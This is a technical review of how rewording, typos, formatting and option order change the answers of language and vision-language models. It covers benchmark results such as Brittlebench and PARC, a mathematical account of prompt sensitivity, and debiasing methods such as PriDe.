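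Typos and spacing changes were much more damaging, but the researchers applied them heavily. At the default setting, every word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, and every character in a chosen word had a 50% chance of changing. Few users make that many typos. To check that the altered questions were still answerable, the researchers used a GPT-5 judge, which found that only 5 of 2,400 had lost necessary information and agreed with human experts on 94% of the cases they both assessed. The losses are therefore real failures on readable questions, but they provide little evidence about the effect of one or two slips in a prompt. For the two larger open-weight models tested with varying amounts of noise, accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos increased.

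Padding mostly lowered the open-weight models' accuracy, and quotation marks were usually the most harmful kind. Unreadable answer tags probably also explain some of this loss, since padding with quotation marks reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to 21.9%, which is worse than guessing.

Adding blank spaces at each end of the prompt raised Claude's accuracy by 1.5 points. There is no obvious reason why blank space should help, so the 0.4-point loss from paraphrasing is probably too small to interpret.

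GPT-5 is the exception on rewording. All 12 changes outside the padding group lowered its score by at least 3.5 points, and for ten of them the loss was between 3.5 and 5.7. Putting spaces around punctuation lowered GPT-5's score by 3.7 points, but Claude's by only 0.2 and the Qwen models' by no more than 0.3. GPT-5's losses are oddly similar for such different edits, which suggests a common cause, perhaps connected with the minimal reasoning setting. The 95% confidence interval for its paraphrasing loss runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points. This interval reflects large differences among the six benchmarks and doesn't include variation between repeated runs.

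Worked examples in the prompt didn't reliably help. With them, the worst paraphrase lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 4.3 points and Qwen3 8B's by 3.2, compared with zero and 0.6 without them. The examples may set up a pattern that a reworded question then breaks, although the experiment didn't test this.

### Changes in model rankings

A single change altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This sounds dramatic, but the order counts as changed even if two neighbours with nearly equal scores swap places. The rank correlation is more informative. For six models,

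$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{6(6^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places model *i* moves. One swap between neighbours gives 0.94, and three separate swaps give 0.83. The average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and between 0.84 and 0.89 for the three kinds of paraphrase, equivalent to two or three swaps between neighbours. Line breaks and quotation marks gave 0.63 and 0.67, which means much larger moves.

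So rewording would rarely turn a weak model into a strong one on these tests, but it could easily change which of two similar models ranks higher. This is a problem for leaderboards, where the top models often have similar scores.

### Written answers and combined changes

Romanou and colleagues also tested two open-weight models on tasks that require a written solution. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the altered spellings into their code. If the prompt split "number" into "numbe r", the program contained the same split and failed to run, though its underlying logic was often still correct. Such changes may not preserve the meaning of a programming prompt, where the exact spelling of a name is part of the request, and the check for lost information covered only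 the multiple-choice tests.

The results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, are harder to interpret. Padding lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while augmentation raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 53.8% to 65.6%. Both starting scores are surprisingly low for models of this size. The scorer may have missed many correct answers. If so, some prompts could have changed how the models presented their answers more than how well they calculated.

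The researchers also tested Qwen3 8B on MMLU with pairs of changes. Some pairs cut accuracy by as much as 45 points, far more than either change did alone. The order in which they applied the two changes also affected the result.

### Does reasoning help?

Romanou and colleagues tested whether written reasoning helps Claude Opus 4.5 cope with typos, deleted words and extra spaces in a prompt. These errors lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without reasoning and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it. Reasoning raised accuracy on prompts with and without errors, but reduced the loss by only 0.4 points, about a seventh. A GPT-5 judge also rated the reasoning slightly lower when the prompt contained errors.

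These losses are smaller than those in the main results, where the same three changes lowered Claude's score by 4.3, 4.6 and 6.5 points, possibly because the reasoning experiment left out questions for which the software couldn't extract an answer. The two analyses may also weight the benchmarks differently. If extraction explains much of the gap, some of Claude's apparent brittleness in the main results comes from replies that the software couldn't read.

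The experiment covers one model and three kinds of noise. It doesn't show how much reasoning would help with a genuine rewording, which hurt Claude's performance only slightly. GPT-5 did poorly on paraphrases, so it would be a better test, but the researchers ran it only with minimal reasoning.

### Medical questions

Small average losses matter more if a changed answer could harm someone. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three adapted to medicine) on MedMCQA, a large set of medical exam questions, using 100 samples for each type of prompt change. The share of responses counted as valid was 98% to 99% for the original prompts, and fell by about 2 to 3 percentage points when the prompt used different medical terms and by about 5 to 6 points when its sentence structure changed.

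These results don't support Alkaeed's stronger claim that minor rewording makes medical models dangerous. The sample is small, the models are old, and the main results measure valid responses and similarity to a reference answer, not clinical harm. The substitutions also don't all preserve meaning. One replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to a patient's body, with "stethoscope", the instrument. The paraphrases that Yang and colleagues used as a baseline provide better evidence that rewording can change answers to individual medical questions.

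### A case where meaning mattered and wording didn't

In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how nine models choose between a person or animal at little risk and an object about to be damaged. In one prompt, a healthy dog stands in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in, and the model must say which it would deal with first. The models often chose the dog, and their written reasoning often included a general rule that living beings come before property.

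The researchers edited that reasoning and let the models continue from the edited version. Removing the rule made three Qwen models choose the person or animal 10 to 15 percentage points less often, but rewording it without changing its meaning did not. In a separate test on four models, inserting the rule made them choose the person or animal 19 to 38 points more often, while a reminder of the facts moved choices towards the object by at most 5.2 points.

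This is the pattern expected of a model that responds to meaning. However, the researchers reworded the models' own reasoning rather than the user's question, and the average could stay the same even if individual answers changed.

The same study shows that some newer models change their answers on many prompts even when the wording stays the same. Li and colleagues gave every model each of 285 prompts four times. GPT-5.6 Sol switched between the two choices on about 8% of the prompts, DeepSeek V4 Pro on 35% and GLM 5.3 Flash on 38%.

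### Why equivalent prompts give different outputs

Tokenization offers a fairly simple explanation for why typos and odd spacing affect a model. A tokenizer may have a single token for a familiar word but split a misspelt version into several unfamiliar pieces, so the model receives a very different input. An ordinary paraphrase keeps most words whole. This explanation fits the *Brittlebench* results, but it doesn't explain why a model responds differently to two cleanly written prompts with the same meaning.

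Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. Suppose two equivalent prompts produce the vectors $h_0$ and $h_1$ at some layer of a model. The remaining layers turn each vector into a probability, $\pi(y \mid h)$, for an answer *y*. If the vectors are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line, gives

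$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \cdot (h_1 - h_0)$$

The gradient, $\nabla_h \log \pi$, describes how quickly the log probability changes as the vector moves in each direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a product of this kind cannot be larger than the lengths of its two parts multiplied together:

$$|\Delta \log \pi(y \mid h)| \lesssim \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|$$

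A model could therefore guarantee similar answers by keeping equivalent prompts close together (a small $\|\Delta h\|$) or by reacting weakly to the distance between them (a small gradient). Liu and Chu argue that language models do too little of either. They compared 12 prompt templates on 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across those layers, but not enough to stop the upper bound from rising.

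They contrast this with ResNet, an image classifier. Through most of its layers, ResNet moved pictures of the same class closer together, and tighter clusters were associated with better classification. They argue that language models move equivalent prompts apart, and so have to learn the right answer to each wording separately.

Liu and Chu rescaled the ResNet vectors to length 1 before measuring distances, so no distance could exceed 2. The distance of 70 in the language model must come from vectors that were not rescaled. This weakens the comparison, because if those vectors get longer from layer to layer, the distance between them can grow even as their directions become more similar.

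A high upper bound also doesn't mean that the answer changes much. Under the straight-line approximation, the size of the change is

$$\|\nabla_h \log \pi\| \cdot \|\Delta h\| \cdot |\cos \varphi|$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradient and the difference between the two prompts. If they are at right angles, the answer stays the same however far apart the prompts are. In a space with 3,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{3000}$, or 0.02, so the true change could be a small fraction of the bound. The approximation itself also becomes less trustworthy as the distance grows.

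### Evidence for the Taylor-expansion account

Liu and Chu compared their bound with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, which is how often a model is right under one prompt and wrong under another, averaged over pairs of prompts. Within each model family, models with a higher bound were also more sensitive. But this is weak evidence, because each family contributed only two or three models and a straight line fits any two points.

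Their most direct evidence comes from a technique usually called activation patching. They ran one prompt, replaced its vector at a chosen layer with the vector from an equivalent prompt, and let the model finish the calculation. The table shows the remaining difference in the log probability of the correct answer for Qwen1.5 4B on ARC, and the last column converts it into a ratio of probabilities.

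| Layer of the replacement | Difference in log probability | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway through | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The difference shrank in all 11 models, and it shrank more when the replacement came later. This confirms that the vectors carry the information that separates the two outputs. However, copying part of one run into another should make their outputs more alike for almost any pair of prompts, even two with different meanings. The test therefore locates the difference but doesn't explain why it remains after training.

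In nearly all the models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did, possibly because the templates end differently. Some end with "Answer:", which makes a letter the natural next token, while others stop after the last option, where a model may reasonably predict something other than a letter. Part of the effect therefore has more to do with first-token scoring than with the model's ability to answer the question.

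Sclar and colleagues found independent evidence that format strongly affects a model's internal state. They trained a simple classifier on vectors from the last layer of LLaMA-2-7B, taken just before it produced an answer, to identify which of ten formats the prompt had used. The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks. Tasks on which the formats were easier to tell apart tended to have a larger spread, with a correlation of 0.42 when the prompt had one worked example and 0.56 when it had five.

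Together, these studies make it plausible that models fail to discard irrelevant details of a prompt before answering. In most of the models that Liu and Chu tested, typos moved the internal vectors furthest, followed by odd spacing and punctuation, and then paraphrases, which is consistent with what *Brittlebench* found about which details matter. But neither account can predict whether a given change will help or hurt, or why a format that works for one model fails with another. The internal evidence also comes from models with at most 7 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

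### Training models and rewriting prompts

The most direct remedy would be to train a model on many wordings of the same question and reward it for giving the same answer to each. Ordinary instruction tuning exposes the model to a wide variety of instructions but doesn't require it to answer equivalent ones the same way. Sclar and colleagues still found a large spread in Falcon-7B after instruction tuning. Romanou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sun, Shaib and Wallace in which instruction-tuned models consistently did worse on instructions that people had paraphrased.

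Consistency training adds the requirement that a model's output stay consistent across paraphrased inputs. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method of this type, Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning. The training also has to reward correct answers, because a model can be consistently wrong, and it must leave the model able to respond to small edits that change the meaning, such as an added "not".

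Claude Opus 4.5's small loss on paraphrases could mean that developers have already trained much of this weakness away. Its larger losses from typos suggest that any such training didn't help with every kind of change. But *Brittlebench* compares finished models, which differ in size, data and training method, so it can't show which of these made the difference.

Xie and colleagues took another approach and changed the prompts instead of the model. They began with 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, and Grok 4 Fast graded the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with a high average score across their 11 versions also tended to have stable scores. With *y* as the average and *x* as the standard deviation, the fitted line was

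$$y = 93.6 - 1.083x, \qquad R^2 = 0.70$$

What Xie and colleagues call a scaling law may have a simpler explanation. Bad variants alone could produce such a line by lowering the average and increasing the variation at the same time. Besides rewording the instruction, some variants added irrelevant background, vague qualifiers such as "roughly", or typos. Suppose six of the 11 versions each lose *d* points and the other five lose none. The average falls by $6d/11$, or about $0.55d$, and the standard deviation rises to $d\sqrt{6 \times 5}/11$, or about $0.50d$. The average therefore falls by about 1.1 points for each point of standard deviation, which is close to the fitted slope, though the match may be a coincidence.

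The researchers then found two kinds of wording that were unusually common in the prompts with high and stable scores: technical terms, such as "algorithm" and "protocol", and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". They built a program that adds both kinds to a user's prompt and tested it on six types of task with 2,000 samples each. On code generation, it cut the variation in scores by 40.7% without lowering the average.

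That still leaves more than half of the original variation. The improved prompts don't always ask for the same thing as the originals. A user who writes "fix the code" may not want it changed to "debug the implementation based on syntax standards", and an added request for bullet points changes what counts as a good answer. Some of the gain probably comes from making vague requests more specific, which would help a human reader too. More specific prompts are useful in practice, but they leave the model's sensitivity to equivalent prompts unchanged.

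## Option order in text-only models

Language models often change their answers to multiple-choice questions when the options appear in a different order, even though the order normally carries no information about which option is correct. A small bias towards one label or one position in the list can cause this if the model gives its top options similar probabilities.

Suppose a researcher reads the answer by comparing the model's scores for the labels "A" and "B". Suppose also that each score is the sum of two parts: *c*, for how well the option's content fits the question, and *b*, a bonus for its label and place. With content 1 under A and content 2 under B,

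$$z_A - z_B = (c_1 - c_2) + (b_A - b_B)$$

Swapping the contents reverses the sign of the first bracket but not the second. The model therefore chooses the same content in both orders only if

$$|c_1 - c_2| > |b_A - b_B|$$

If A's bonus is 0.5 higher than B's and the options' content scores differ by 2, the model picks the same content after the options are swapped. If the scores differ by only 0.3, the model answers A both times, so it picks different content after the swap. The same bias can therefore be harmless on easy questions, where the gap in content scores is large, but decide the answer on hard ones, where the gap is small.

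### The best and worst orders in 2023

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, measured how much reordering the options could raise or lower accuracy. They tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on commonsense questions with five options (CSQA), three MMLU subjects with four options, and a logical deduction task with three options. For each question, they used the known correct answer to look for the option order that helped the model most and the one that hurt it most.

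| Test | GPT-4, original order | GPT-4, worst to best | InstructGPT, original order | InstructGPT, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 84.3% | 71.7–94.6% | 72.3% | 48.3–91.4% |
| Logical deduction | 92.3% | 84.2–97.3% | 64.0% | 24.6–98.7% |
| Abstract algebra | 57.0% | 27.0–80.0% | 33.0% | 2.0–72.0% |
| High school chemistry | 71.9% | 48.3–90.1% | 44.8% | 16.3–82.8% |
| Professional law | 66.1% | 53.4–78.2% | 48.6% | 23.7–74.3% |

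The gaps range from 13.1 to 74.1 percentage points, which the 2023 version of the paper rounds to "approximately 13% to 75%". That version also reports a larger gap of 81 points, with InstructGPT's accuracy on logical deduction ranging from 16% to 97% when the prompt included one worked example. A conference version followed in 2024, so it helps to check which version and experiment a quoted range comes from.

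An ordinary reshuffle would change a benchmark score by much less than these gaps, because the best and worst orders are chosen separately for each question. The gap is the share of questions that the model gets right in some orders and wrong in others. A model that made a new random guess for each of the 24 orders of a four-option question would almost certainly be right at least once and wrong at least once, so its gap would be nearly 100 points. InstructGPT's 70-point gap on abstract algebra, where it scored only a little above chance, is therefore less surprising than it looks.

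Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that order matters when a model is uncertain between its top two or three options and a positional bias determines which one it picks. Several of their results fit this explanation. The gap was larger on tests where the model made more errors, and order also affected InstructGPT on over 60% of the questions where it affected GPT-4. Many of those questions had two options with similar meanings, such as "overpriced" and "expensive".

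The researchers also asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions. This evidence would be stronger with the figure for stable questions for comparison, since a model might answer yes to nearly everything.

In another test, the researchers had each model rank the options and then removed all but its top two. The correct answer was in GPT-4's top two for 95.1% of CSQA questions, but removing the other three options left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.2%, so the difficulty was evidently in choosing between the top two. This alone doesn't show that position decided the choice, but moving the two options did have an effect. When the researchers put them far apart, usually first and last, the gap was 20% to 72% of its original size. It was 1% to 38% when they fixed the two next to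 each other and reordered only the other options.

### Separating the label from the place

In a normal list, A comes first, so a model that favours A could be responding to the letter (token bias) or to the first position (position bias). Researchers call the two together "selection bias". Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to separate the two biases in 20 models.

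Zheng and colleagues measured bias by how much a model's accuracy varied with the position of the correct answer. A model that finds 80% of the correct answers placed at A but only 60% of those at D probably favours A. The standard deviation of these percentages was 5.5 points for GPT-3.5 on MMLU. Shuffling the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, broke the link between letter and position but left the standard deviation nearly unchanged at 5.1. Removing the labels and asking GPT-3.5 to write out its chosen option reduced it to 1.0. They concluded that token bias was a main cause and that position bias was weaker and less regular.

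Removing the labels also changes how the model has to answer, which complicates this conclusion. For the open-weight models, the researchers had to compare the probabilities of whole options, adjusted for length, and accuracy usually fell. Some models, including LLaMA 30B, still had a pronounced bias without labels, and the bias grew slightly in LLaMA 2 13B and 70B on two of the three benchmarks.

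Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, used a more symmetrical design that keeps the labels but moves them and the contents independently. With three options, the prompts look like this:

| Prompt | First line | Second line | Third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. red | B. blue | C. green |
| Labels reversed | C. red | B. blue | A. green |
| Lines reversed | C. green | B. blue | A. red |
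| Contents reversed | A. green | B. blue | C. red |

Reversing only the labels tests token bias, because each answer text stays in its place. Reversing whole lines tests position bias, because each answer text keeps its label. Reversing only the answer texts changes both the label and the place of every option except a middle one, as an ordinary reshuffle usually does. The researchers compared each altered prompt with the original and calculated a flip rate for each pair, which is how often the model chose a different answer text.

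| Model and test | Labels reversed | Lines reversed | Contents reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, MMLU | 15.9% | 25.6% | 32.1% |
| Gemini Pro, MMLU | 19.0% | 32.1% | 36.3% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 24.2% | 31.0% | 28.8% |
| LLaMA 2 70B, MMLU | 55.1% | 49.6% | 42.6% |
| LLaMA 2 7B, Winogrande | 4.3% | 96.6% | 100% |
| LLaMA 2 13B, Winogrande | 88.7% | 3.8% | 99.6% |
| LLaMA 2 70B, Winogrande | 96.3% | 20.1% | 100% |

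The difference is clearest on Winogrande, a commonsense test with two options per question. A model that always chose the same place would never flip when the labels moved and would always flip when the lines moved, and LLaMA 2 7B comes close to this. A model that always chose the same letter would do the opposite, as the 13B and 70B versions nearly do. All three scored slightly below 50% on this test, so they were probably guessing. Token bias and position bias therefore both occur, and two models from the same family can differ in which one they have.

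Among the three stronger models, position had more effect than the label in 17 of 18 model-test combinations. This does not necessarily contradict Zheng and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. A model with an even spread of accuracy has no overall favourite, but a flip rate also includes changes that go in different directions on different questions. Removing labels could therefore eliminate an overall preference for C and still leave many individual answers dependent on order.

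### PriDe: estimating the bias and dividing it out

Zheng and colleagues also developed a correction called PriDe, for "debiasing with prior estimation". It assumes that the probability a model gives to a label is the product of a label prior, *q*, which is the model's bias towards that label, and a content preference, *r*, which is its view of the option itself. If $\sigma(i)$ is the content that appears under label *i* in order $\sigma$, then

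$$P_\sigma(i) = \frac{q(i)\, r(\sigma(i))}{Z_\sigma}$$

where $Z_\sigma$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the sum of a content score and a bonus from the start of this section, written in probabilities. Because A always comes first, *q* includes both token bias and position bias, so the method doesn't need to separate them.

To isolate *q*, the method asks the same question in *k* cyclic shifts, where *k* is the number of options. Each shift moves every content up one place and sends the first to the end. Taking logarithms and averaging over the shifts gives

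$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_\sigma \log P_\sigma(i) = \log q(i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log r(j) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_\sigma \log Z_\sigma$$

Over a full cycle, each label is paired with each content exactly once. The second term on the right is therefore the same for every label, and so is the third. Only the label prior differs, so exponentiating the averages and rescaling them to add up to 1 recovers it:

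$$q(i) = \frac{\exp\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_\sigma \log P_\sigma(i)\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_\sigma \log P_\sigma(m)\right)}$$

The derivation never uses the correct answer, so the method works on unmarked questions.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. A model has label priors of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for A to D. On one question it has content preferences of 0.30 for *w*, 0.10 for *x*, 0.15 for *y* and 0.45 for *z*. A researcher can't see any of these numbers, only the probabilities they produce:

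| Order of contents | A | B | C | D | Content chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w, x, y, z* | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.200 | *w* |
| *x, y, z, w* | 0.195 | 0.220 | 0.439 | 0.146 | *z* |
| *y, z, w, x* | 0.226 | 0.509 | 0.226 | 0.038 | *z* |
| *z, w, x, y* | 0.590 | 0.295 | 0.066 | 0.049 | *z* |

The model prefers *z* but answers *w* in the first order, because *w* has the most favoured label and *z* the least favoured. The geometric means of the columns are about 0.343, 0.258, 0.172 and 0.086. Dividing these by their total, 0.858, recovers the priors of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

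PriDe repeats this for a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and averages the priors. It then runs each remaining question only once and divides each label's probability by its average prior. Suppose the model gives A to D probabilities of 0.50, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.25 on a new question. Dividing by the average priors gives 1.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, which rescale to 0.26, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.53, so the answer changes from A to D.

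Zheng and colleagues' estimates of the priors were similar whether they used 2% or 20% of the questions. Priors from one subject also worked reasonably well on others, though accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, and the new answer was usually one of the model's original top two, which fits Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's explanation. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were shuffled and that it should consider them fairly didn't help, and the measure of bias rose from 5.5 to 6.1.

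PriDe's main weakness is that it uses one average prior. If a model favours the first option on some questions and the last on others, the average could be flat, and the correction would do nothing for either group. The method also needs label probabilities, which some hosted services don't provide. For GPT-3.5, the researchers approximated them by sampling 100 answers per prompt. PriDe also has the same problems as first-token scoring when chat models don't begin their replies with a letter.

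### The cost of averaging over orders

The alternative is to ask each question with its options in several orders, then average the probabilities for each option's content or take a majority vote. Averaging over every possible order makes the original order irrelevant, but *k* options have *k*! orders. The table gives the number of requests per question, with PriDe estimating its prior on 5% of the questions.

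| Options | All orders | Cyclic shifts | PriDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 10 | 1.45 |

The 14,042 questions in MMLU require about 337,000 requests for all orders, 56,000 for cyclic shifts and 16,000 for PriDe. Cyclic shifts put every option under every label but keep the options in the same cyclic sequence, so a different starting order could give a different average. Zheng and colleagues found similar results with other sets of orders that paired each label with each option once. CircularEval, a scoring rule for VLMs, also uses cyclic shifts, but counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every shift.

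Combining a model's answers across option orders can also improve accuracy. In Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's tests, a majority vote over ten random orders raised InstructGPT's accuracy by up to 8 points and GPT-4's by up to 2.

### Has the effect shrunk?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated a test that Zheng and colleagues had used on older models. Both groups put the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, then C, then D, and compared the four accuracies. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions when the prompt had no worked examples. The first four rows come from Zheng and colleagues.

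| Model | Answering directly | After step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 30.8 | – |
| LLaMA 30B | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.3 | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 7.1 | – |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The gap has clearly shrunk on this test, but less than it first appears. When answering directly, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3 235B still have larger gaps than LLaMA 2 70B did. The gap in direct answers doesn't shrink steadily with model size, although Li and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to larger models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had a more consistent effect, reducing the gap in four of these six models and leaving GPT-5.2's unchanged.

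The small gaps are also partly specific to English. On translated questions, again with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3 32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed between 1.6 and 3.4 points in all four other languages tested. With 1,425 questions per language, chance could explain gaps of two or three points, but not gaps of 20 or 30.

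Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, counted changes in individual answers instead. They asked each question with its options in every cyclic shift, at temperature zero. Their flip rate is the share of questions on which the model didn't choose the same content in every shift. The last column gives the measure of uneven accuracy that Zheng and colleagues used.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate per question | ARC-Challenge flip rate per question | MMLU unevenness |
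|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 6.1% | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 8.4% | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 14.2% | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 30.0% | 5.6 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no overall preference for any position, yet reordering the options changed its answer on more than a fifth of the MMLU questions. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a study of small language models, gives an exact relation that explains how this can happen. When each option appears equally often in every position, the unevenness in how often a model picks each letter equals its flip rate (the share of questions whose answer changes with order) multiplied by the unevenness among those flipped questions alone. A question with a stable answer adds equally to each letter's count, so only flipped questions can make the counts uneven, and their effects may cancel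 out.

These flip rates count questions, while the ones from 2024 count pairs of answers, so comparing them requires a conversion. If a model's answers to four shifts aren't all the same, at least three of the six pairs of answers disagree. GPT-4.1 mini's rate per pair on MMLU is therefore between 10% and 20%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's is between 11% and 23%. Wei and colleagues measured 29% to 36% for PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 when they reversed the contents. The comparison is rough because the prompts and rearrangements differ, but it suggests a real decline.

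Some of the remaining flips aren't failures. Hanna and Feng note that 78 of the MMLU questions have options such as "all of the above", which changes meaning when moved to the top of the list. Some other flips may be run-to-run noise.

The decline also doesn't prove that the underlying bias is weaker. If order matters mainly when a model is uncertain, a model that can answer more questions will flip less often even if its bias towards A is as strong as before. All four models had lower flip rates on ARC-Challenge, where they were more accurate, than on MMLU. *Bits or permutations?* cites a study by Tamba that ran every possible order on four commercial models and could detect position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, there were too few errors for a bias to show. Current models may therefore look stable on MMLU partly because it has become easy for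 them, and order could matter again on a harder test.

### Reasoning models

Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length before answering as "nearly immune to position bias". Their multiple-choice evidence comes from two DeepSeek models. Turning on thinking mode made DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy more even across positions, but DeepSeek-V4's was already so even that there was little to improve.

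Uniform accuracy may again hide unstable answers. When Hanna and Feng told Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, its unevenness on MMLU fell from 5.6 to 0.8, but its flip rate only fell from 54.7% to 53.3%. Reasoning helped GPT-4.1 mini more, cutting its flip rate from 20.3% to about 13% and raising its accuracy by 7 points. Neither is a dedicated reasoning model, so these results don't refute Li and colleagues, but they show why testing their claim requires counting individual flips.

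Reasoning models have also shown position bias when judging answers. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested models, including DeepSeek-R1, on choosing between several answers, and they consistently favoured the last one. The paper suggests that training on long reasoning followed by a conclusion may lead models to treat whatever comes last as more carefully thought out. But DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a dedicated reasoning model, had a similar bias, so reasoning training may not be the cause. The bias was much weaker on factual questions than on questions of human preference, which often have no clearly correct answer, so a slight bias is more likely to decide the choice.

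## Rewording and reformatting in vision-language models

In PARC, a study by Schmalfuss and colleagues, rewording a question about a picture changes between 8.5% and 25.5% of a VLM's answers, depending on the questions and the kind of rewording. PARC tests 22 VLMs from seven model families on seven multiple-choice datasets, with 11 kinds of change to the question or the picture.

Six of the datasets show two pictures side by side and ask for a comparison, such as "Which road is more paved?", with "Left" and "Right" as the options. They are small because one of the tests required a replacement picture, and the researchers kept only questions for which they could find a suitable one. The seventh dataset, MMBench, has one picture per question and 3.7 options on average. The researchers cleaned its questions by hand, partly to remove clues to the answer. One question mentioned that a dog was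 playing Frisbee, which ruled out two of the options without the picture, so the cleaned version only asks what the dog is doing.

### How many answers change in PARC

Averaged over all models and datasets, chance-corrected consistency with the original question was 0.78 when an instruction replaced the question, 0.73 for a concise wording and 0.63 for a verbose one. These scores are easier to interpret as flip rates. With two options, random guesses agree half the time, so a corrected consistency of *s* means that the share of answers that changed is

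$$f = \frac{1 - s}{2}$$

The score of 0.83 for instructions on the MIT-States dataset therefore means that 8.5% of answers changed, or about five of the 56 questions for a typical model. The table converts the scores for all six two-option datasets into rates of changed answers, each comparing one rewording with the original question.

| Dataset | Questions | Instruction | Concise | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
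| MIT-States | 56 | 8.5% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| MIT-Attributes | 112 | 16.0% | 13.5% | 15.5% |
| VAW-States | 108 | 13.0% | 14.5% | 18.5% |
| VAW-Attributes | 71 | 13.5% | 10.5% | 19.0% |
| NYU-Depth V2 | 385 | 10.5% | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Fashionpedia | 114 | 10.0% | 18.5% | 25.5% |

On MMBench, where guesses agree about 27% of the time, the rates are roughly 9%, 12% and 15%.

Verbose wording caused the most changes on every dataset except MIT-Attributes, perhaps partly because the verbose questions could drift further from the originals. The researchers gave LLaMA3-70B worked examples of how to turn a question into an instruction, but for the verbose version they only told it to lengthen the question, keep the meaning and invent nothing.

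Across the six two-option datasets, verbose wording changed 20% of answers but lowered average accuracy only from about 74% to 70%. With two options, every changed answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so about 12% of answers must have become wrong and about 8% must have become right.

Harmless changes to the picture had similar effects. Average consistency was 0.79 for blurring, 0.67 for a 90-degree rotation and 0.63 for brightening. Brightening the picture and also turning the question into an instruction gave 0.59, only slightly lower than brightening alone.

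### Prompts that change the correct answer

VLMs did much worse on the prompts that test comprehension, where the correct answer changed and their own answer should have changed with it.

| Change | Example or description | Corrected consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Which road is not more paved?" | 0.35 |
| "Less" for "more" | "Which road is less paved?" | 0.24 |
| Antonym | "Which road is more unpaved?" | 0.09 |
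| Swapped pictures | left and right pictures trade places | 0.46 |
| Exchanged picture | a new picture makes the other side correct | 0.00 |

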